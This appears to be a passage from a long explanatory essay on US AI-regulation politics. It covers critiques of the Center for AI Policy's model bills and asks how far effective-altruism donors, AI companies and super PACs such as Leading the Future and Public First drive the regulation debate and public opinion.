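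The next clause in CAIP's bill was worse because it would count a rule as substantially different if one threshold or consequence had changed by 20%. If Congress cancelled a rule that applied above 10²⁵ operations, the agency could have reissued it at 1.2 × 10²⁵. Mowshowitz wanted the clause removed and conceded that Chilson had a strong point here.

Other critics thought the bill would not survive in court. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", a term for government bans on speech before publication. Mowshowitz dismissed this as crying wolf but did not address the legal argument, which has some force when an agency decides who may publish a model. Matt Mittelsteadt objected to a clause directing judges to rewrite any unconstitutional part of the law to reduce risk as far as the Constitution allowed.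 Mowshowitz defended the clause but granted that American courts do not normally have this power.

### Doubts among people who wanted a law

Mowshowitz considered the bill a serious and thoughtful draft, and agreed that the government should monitor advanced chips and large training runs and require permits for the most dangerous models. A friend of his with experience in politics called it "a very good v1", but thought CAIP should have put the work inside an agency that already had staff and enforcement powers.

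Mowshowitz objected mainly to the scoring of permit applications. A company could spend a fortune on training a system without knowing what would get it a permit. One factor was the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation", which he feared an administration could use to lock out newcomers or refuse someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk. AFTF had the same worry about regulatory capture, though Mowshowitz had mocked its manifesto a month earlier. He wanted clear safety requirements instead of points, and more of them in the statute. He also thought CAIP had set civil liability about as high as it could go.

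Readers on AI safety forums had other complaints. One estimated that the draft contained at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law, and expected it to do more harm than good if anyone seriously tried to enact it. Any one of so many untested ideas could cause the whole bill to fail. Another reader accepted that superhuman AI is dangerous but complained that CAIP had written the bill as if only America had computers.

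Green-Lowe later responded to the point about other countries, arguing that the security rules for data centres would slow the flow of American technology to China, and that this would outweigh the few weeks American companies might lose to safety testing. He may be right about copying and theft, but no American permit system can stop a foreign laboratory from doing its own research.

### The 2025 rewrite

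CAIP published a second version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. Green-Lowe described it as "more Republican-friendly", relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The Center for AI Policy's press release (2025) and Green-Lowe's account show how much had changed.

| | 2024 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Registration from 10²⁴ operations, permits for high-concern systems | General-purpose systems whose developers spend at least $1 billion on training |
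| Narrow systems | Fast-track form | Exempt |
| Basis for a permit | Scores from three randomly chosen judges | Report by an independent private auditor, which a federal office reviews |
| Chip reporting | A form for each transfer of a covered chip, according to Chilson | Reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter |
| Private lawsuits | Strict liability, with possible punitive damages | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
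| Emergency powers | Yes | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties |

Under this version, neither the weather company nor the startup with the $3 million open model would have had to file anything. A firm as rich as Meta would still have needed a permit to release the weights of its largest model. The $1 billion floor also removes most of the worry about regulatory capture, because a company that can spend that much on training can afford an audit.

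Green-Lowe argued that audits should be compulsory because developers who hired outside evaluators voluntarily, as some already did, could rush the work or let the evaluators see only a preliminary version of the model. If a developer could not release its model without a satisfactory audit, the auditors could insist on proper access. But an auditor with only a few very large clients has a reason to keep them happy, so much would have depended on the Frontier AI Administration, a new federal office that could have rejected an audit, demanded more safeguards and blocked deployment.

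Developers would therefore still have needed the government's permission before releasing a product. AFTF and Chilson objected to this in principle, so they had no reason to like the second draft much better.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called the new version "overly prescriptive". Its definitions included technical thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations, which the critic expected to cover ordinary models in a few years and perhaps later to miss dangerous ones that needed less computing power. Green-Lowe replied that the agency could update every technical definition by regulation. The critic answered that the bill also fixed the methods of control, which might go out of date too. CAIP could hardly satisfy both this critic and Chilson, since each power to revise the law without Congress adds to the discretion that Chilson feared.

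No member of Congress appears to have introduced either draft. CAIP had not expected quick success. *Model Legislation* acknowledged that the 2025 bill was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress, but described it as close to the minimum that would give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival". CAIP invited congressional offices to use any part of the bill, with or without CAIP's name on it. Green-Lowe hoped that legislators would have a finished plan ready if an AI disaster ever made them want one. He thought a ban on superintelligence research would work better, but congressional staff met the idea with "blank stares".

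Some similar ideas have since reached Congress in a bill that CAIP did not write. In 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whom AFTF had named among the opponents of SB 1047, and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers, the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would group developers into tiers, and those in each higher tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below, according to a summary from Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the private auditors were still independent of the AI industry.

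## Whether a few donors drive the push for AI regulation

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) said in a notice to its readers that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had written and co-sponsored the bill. AFTF also said that CAIS was "linked to" the effective altruism donors Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and was later an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

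People who say a few donors drive the push for AI regulation tend to make four claims: that donors linked to effective altruism (EA) fund much of the advocacy for AI safety laws, that these donors coordinate the advocacy, that it benefits AI companies in which they have invested, and that the public would not be worried about AI without it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

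### The notice about SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener was the bill's author and was responsible for what went into it, though CAIS may well have written some of the text, as outside sponsors often do. The CAIS Action Fund was only one of three sponsors. AFTF left out the other two, the youth organisation Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power.

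AFTF's claims about two of the donors were better supported. Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, gave CAIS $5.2 million in late 2022. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, paid CAIS $6.5 million earlier that year, according to a court filing by the managers of the bankrupt company. But FTX collapsed 15 months before SB 1047 existed, so Bankman-Fried can't have been paying for the bill. Moskovitz's grant also came long before the bill and went to CAIS, the research charity, rather than its lobbying arm, though the lobbying arm might not have existed without such grants.

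Tallinn's connection is harder to establish. In early 2024, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIS and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. He named Open Philanthropy and the Tallinn-backed Lightspeed Grants as funders of the two groups, but did not specify which funder had supported which group.

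### Fellows and think tanks

Politico had already traced much more of Open Philanthropy's money in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article investigated the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

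This is legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people who work on Capitol Hill. Other organisations, such as TechCongress, also fund congressional technology fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many people who did not share its fears about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs or direct fellows to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates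 who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also promised ideological diversity.

Later reporting supports both sides. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The fellows don't look like a disciplined faction. But a donor that pays for many of the specialists a short-staffed Congress relies on has some influence, even if it doesn't give orders.

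Think tanks received larger sums. RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, $10 million of it for biosecurity. The Washington Examiner reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. With the grants to Horizon and CAIS, the total is more than $130 million. Not all of it should be counted as money for AI regulation, because CSET studies many subjects and some of its researchers concentrate on harms that AI already causes. But AFTF was right that EA-linked donors paid for much of the expertise the safety side relied on.

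### The Center for AI Policy as a test

Politico also found signs of coordination. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom it described as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another policy network. RAND got its first grant of the year for AI that same month. Alstott wrote that he had shown the proposal to about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the proposal was unfinished, and that funders had no influence on its recommendations.

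CAIP is a good test of how far this coordination went, because it wanted the kind of binding federal law that a campaign of "doomers" would presumably want. Its early money came from private donors and Lightspeed, and a commenter on Green-Lowe's 2025 funding appeal said Tallinn had supported CAIP. Open Philanthropy is not known to have given it a grant.

Fundraising was easy at first. Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 the group needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left. It asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other funders for money, and all eight turned it down. None gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties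 that CAIP was a poor use of money.

If Moskovitz or anyone else had been directing a campaign for strict federal law, it seems odd that they would let one of the few groups openly lobbying for such a law close for lack of $1.6 million. CAIP's closure does not rule out coordination, though, because someone running a campaign might drop a weak group and keep the others. The remark about third parties suggests a looser connection among funders. Funders in a small field hear the same gossip, so a group that loses its reputation with a few of them can lose most of its income without anyone planning it.

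Some of the money comes from independent sources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's donations, expected to give out $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says that Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently of it, and that it is glad they do.

The attacks on donors may have hurt CAIP. A government relations specialist who commented on the appeal thought coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. This remains a guess, because Green-Lowe did not list it among the reasons funders gave him.

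### Whether the donors' companies benefit

These donors had close personal and financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company.

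Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic because few others could cope with it. AFTF made the same argument about regulatory capture, but Raji wanted Congress to do more about bias, misinformation and privacy. She thought Open Philanthropy's interest in the risk of extinction was drawing attention away from rules that would constrain the companies now.

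Levine replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs only on the richest developers. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. This answers the accusation of personal greed better than the concern about a conflict of interest, since a donor may favour a company because he believes in it.

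The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements or their donors'. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt licensing, but OpenAI later opposed SB 1047. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Tallinn had a stake in Anthropic but helped to fund CAIP, which wanted the government to be able to stop Anthropic's work. His funding of CAIP is hard to explain as a plan to make money.

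Some people on the safety side suspect a bias in favor of AI companies instead. Another commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal argued that the big funders' stakes in AI companies make them reluctant to fund anything that would slow those companies down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that too many safety advocates might be "too cozy with AI companies".

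Anthropic has since become a direct backer of the campaign for regulation, which gives AFTF's suspicion more substance than it had in 2024.

### AFTF's donors and the industry's money

Open Philanthropy published its grants, so reporters could add them up. Alliance for the Future (AFTF) lists its board and fellows on its website but not its donors, and none of its tax returns seems to be publicly available, so even the size of its budget is unknown. There is no evidence that Marc Andreessen's firm or any other company funded it. But AFTF was linked to the AI industry, in the loose sense of "linked to", because two of its three board members run AI companies.

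AFTF was a small part of a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta in 2024. Nvidia, Andreessen's firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. The campaign tried to persuade Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would help China. It seems to have worked. Representative Ted Lieu had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, but a year later he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

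By Green-Lowe's figures, Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, 15 times what CAIP needed to survive for a year. Meta also lobbies on many other subjects, so this comparison overstates the gap in AI lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, a study of House disclosures, gives clearer evidence that AI lobbying has grown. It counted 68 lobbyists working on data centres in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025.

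In August 2025, supporters of the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its leaders told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Two former congressmen set up a rival network, Public First, a few months later.

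| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Money raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026, by its own account |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on 2026 primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| Spent on the general election by late October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

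The fundraising totals come from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Leading the Future raised about as much in eight months as Open Philanthropy had given to Horizon, CAIS, RAND and CSET over several years. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

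The safety side sometimes outspent its opponents. In the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Estimates of Public First's spending in support of Bores range from $13 million to $15 million. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. Public First also spent $3.5 million supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on Jay Obernolte, the Republican whom AFTF had praised for opposing SB 1047.

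Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million in February 2026 on the condition that none of it went towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Other people must therefore have paid for the advertisements, and the public can't tell who most of them are. The nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors, gave one of the network's super PACs nearly $10 million in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

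Transformer, which had exposed Chau's posts in 2024, criticised its own side of the debate for this in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It pointed out that Leading the Future's super PAC disclosed all of its donors, although the network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not. AFTF's complaint about hidden money is stronger against Public First than it was against Open Philanthropy.

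By 2026 much of the fight over AI regulation was between rival AI companies, so critics can't treat "the industry" as a single donor either. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put political giving by AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms at more than $180 million, counting Anthropic.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by EA billionaires, according to Roytburg's (2025) Fortune article, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She had found hundreds of them and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and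 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder. She called the movement "top down".

AFTF's notice had listed three of those four names a year earlier, but there is no evidence that Sacks or Weiss-Blatt got the idea from AFTF. Anyone who looked into the funding of AI safety would have come across the same donors.

The map is good evidence that a few people supply much of the money, but weaker evidence of central control, because groups can share a donor and a vocabulary without taking instructions. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Fortune that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". The $1 billion covers research into the risks as well as advocacy, so it is not comparable to a lobbying budget. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about ten times as much to climate work in 2023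 alone.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Adelstein argued that a risk is no less serious because rich people worry about it.

### Public opinion

Sacks cited an opinion poll as proof that donors had manufactured public concern. In the poll, 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford's 2025 AI Index has the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. A campaign aimed at Washington is unlikely to have made the Dutch less optimistic than Americans. The Index also shows that American optimism has risen four points since 2022, over the period when the supposed propaganda should have been lowering it.

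Americans have become more hostile to AI since then. The Substack article *The Influence Machine* cites a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 44% a year earlier. Opposition to data centres rose even faster. The American Prospect (2026) reports a Heatmap News poll that found 71% against them and 21% in favour, a 49-point swing in one year. In November voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

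For most of the past decade, the donors Sacks blamed were trying to persuade universities, AI laboratories and government officials, not the public. A study of public opinion by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The foundation had no reason to want that result. If the donors had created the public's fears, people would presumably be most afraid of what the donors were warning about.

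Safety groups have recently begun paying to persuade the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship for online creators who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content, and one sponsored video got 1.6 million views for the British group ControlAI. These campaigns may have contributed to the most recent change in opinion, though no poll can separate their effect from that of layoffs or electricity bills. But they are small compared with the super PACs, and many Americans already disliked AI when they began.

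The industry's side has also paid for persuasion, sometimes less openly. In June 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected Build American AI to fake social media accounts. One of them, "JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI and posted memes that promoted violence to stop AI. Build American AI said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.
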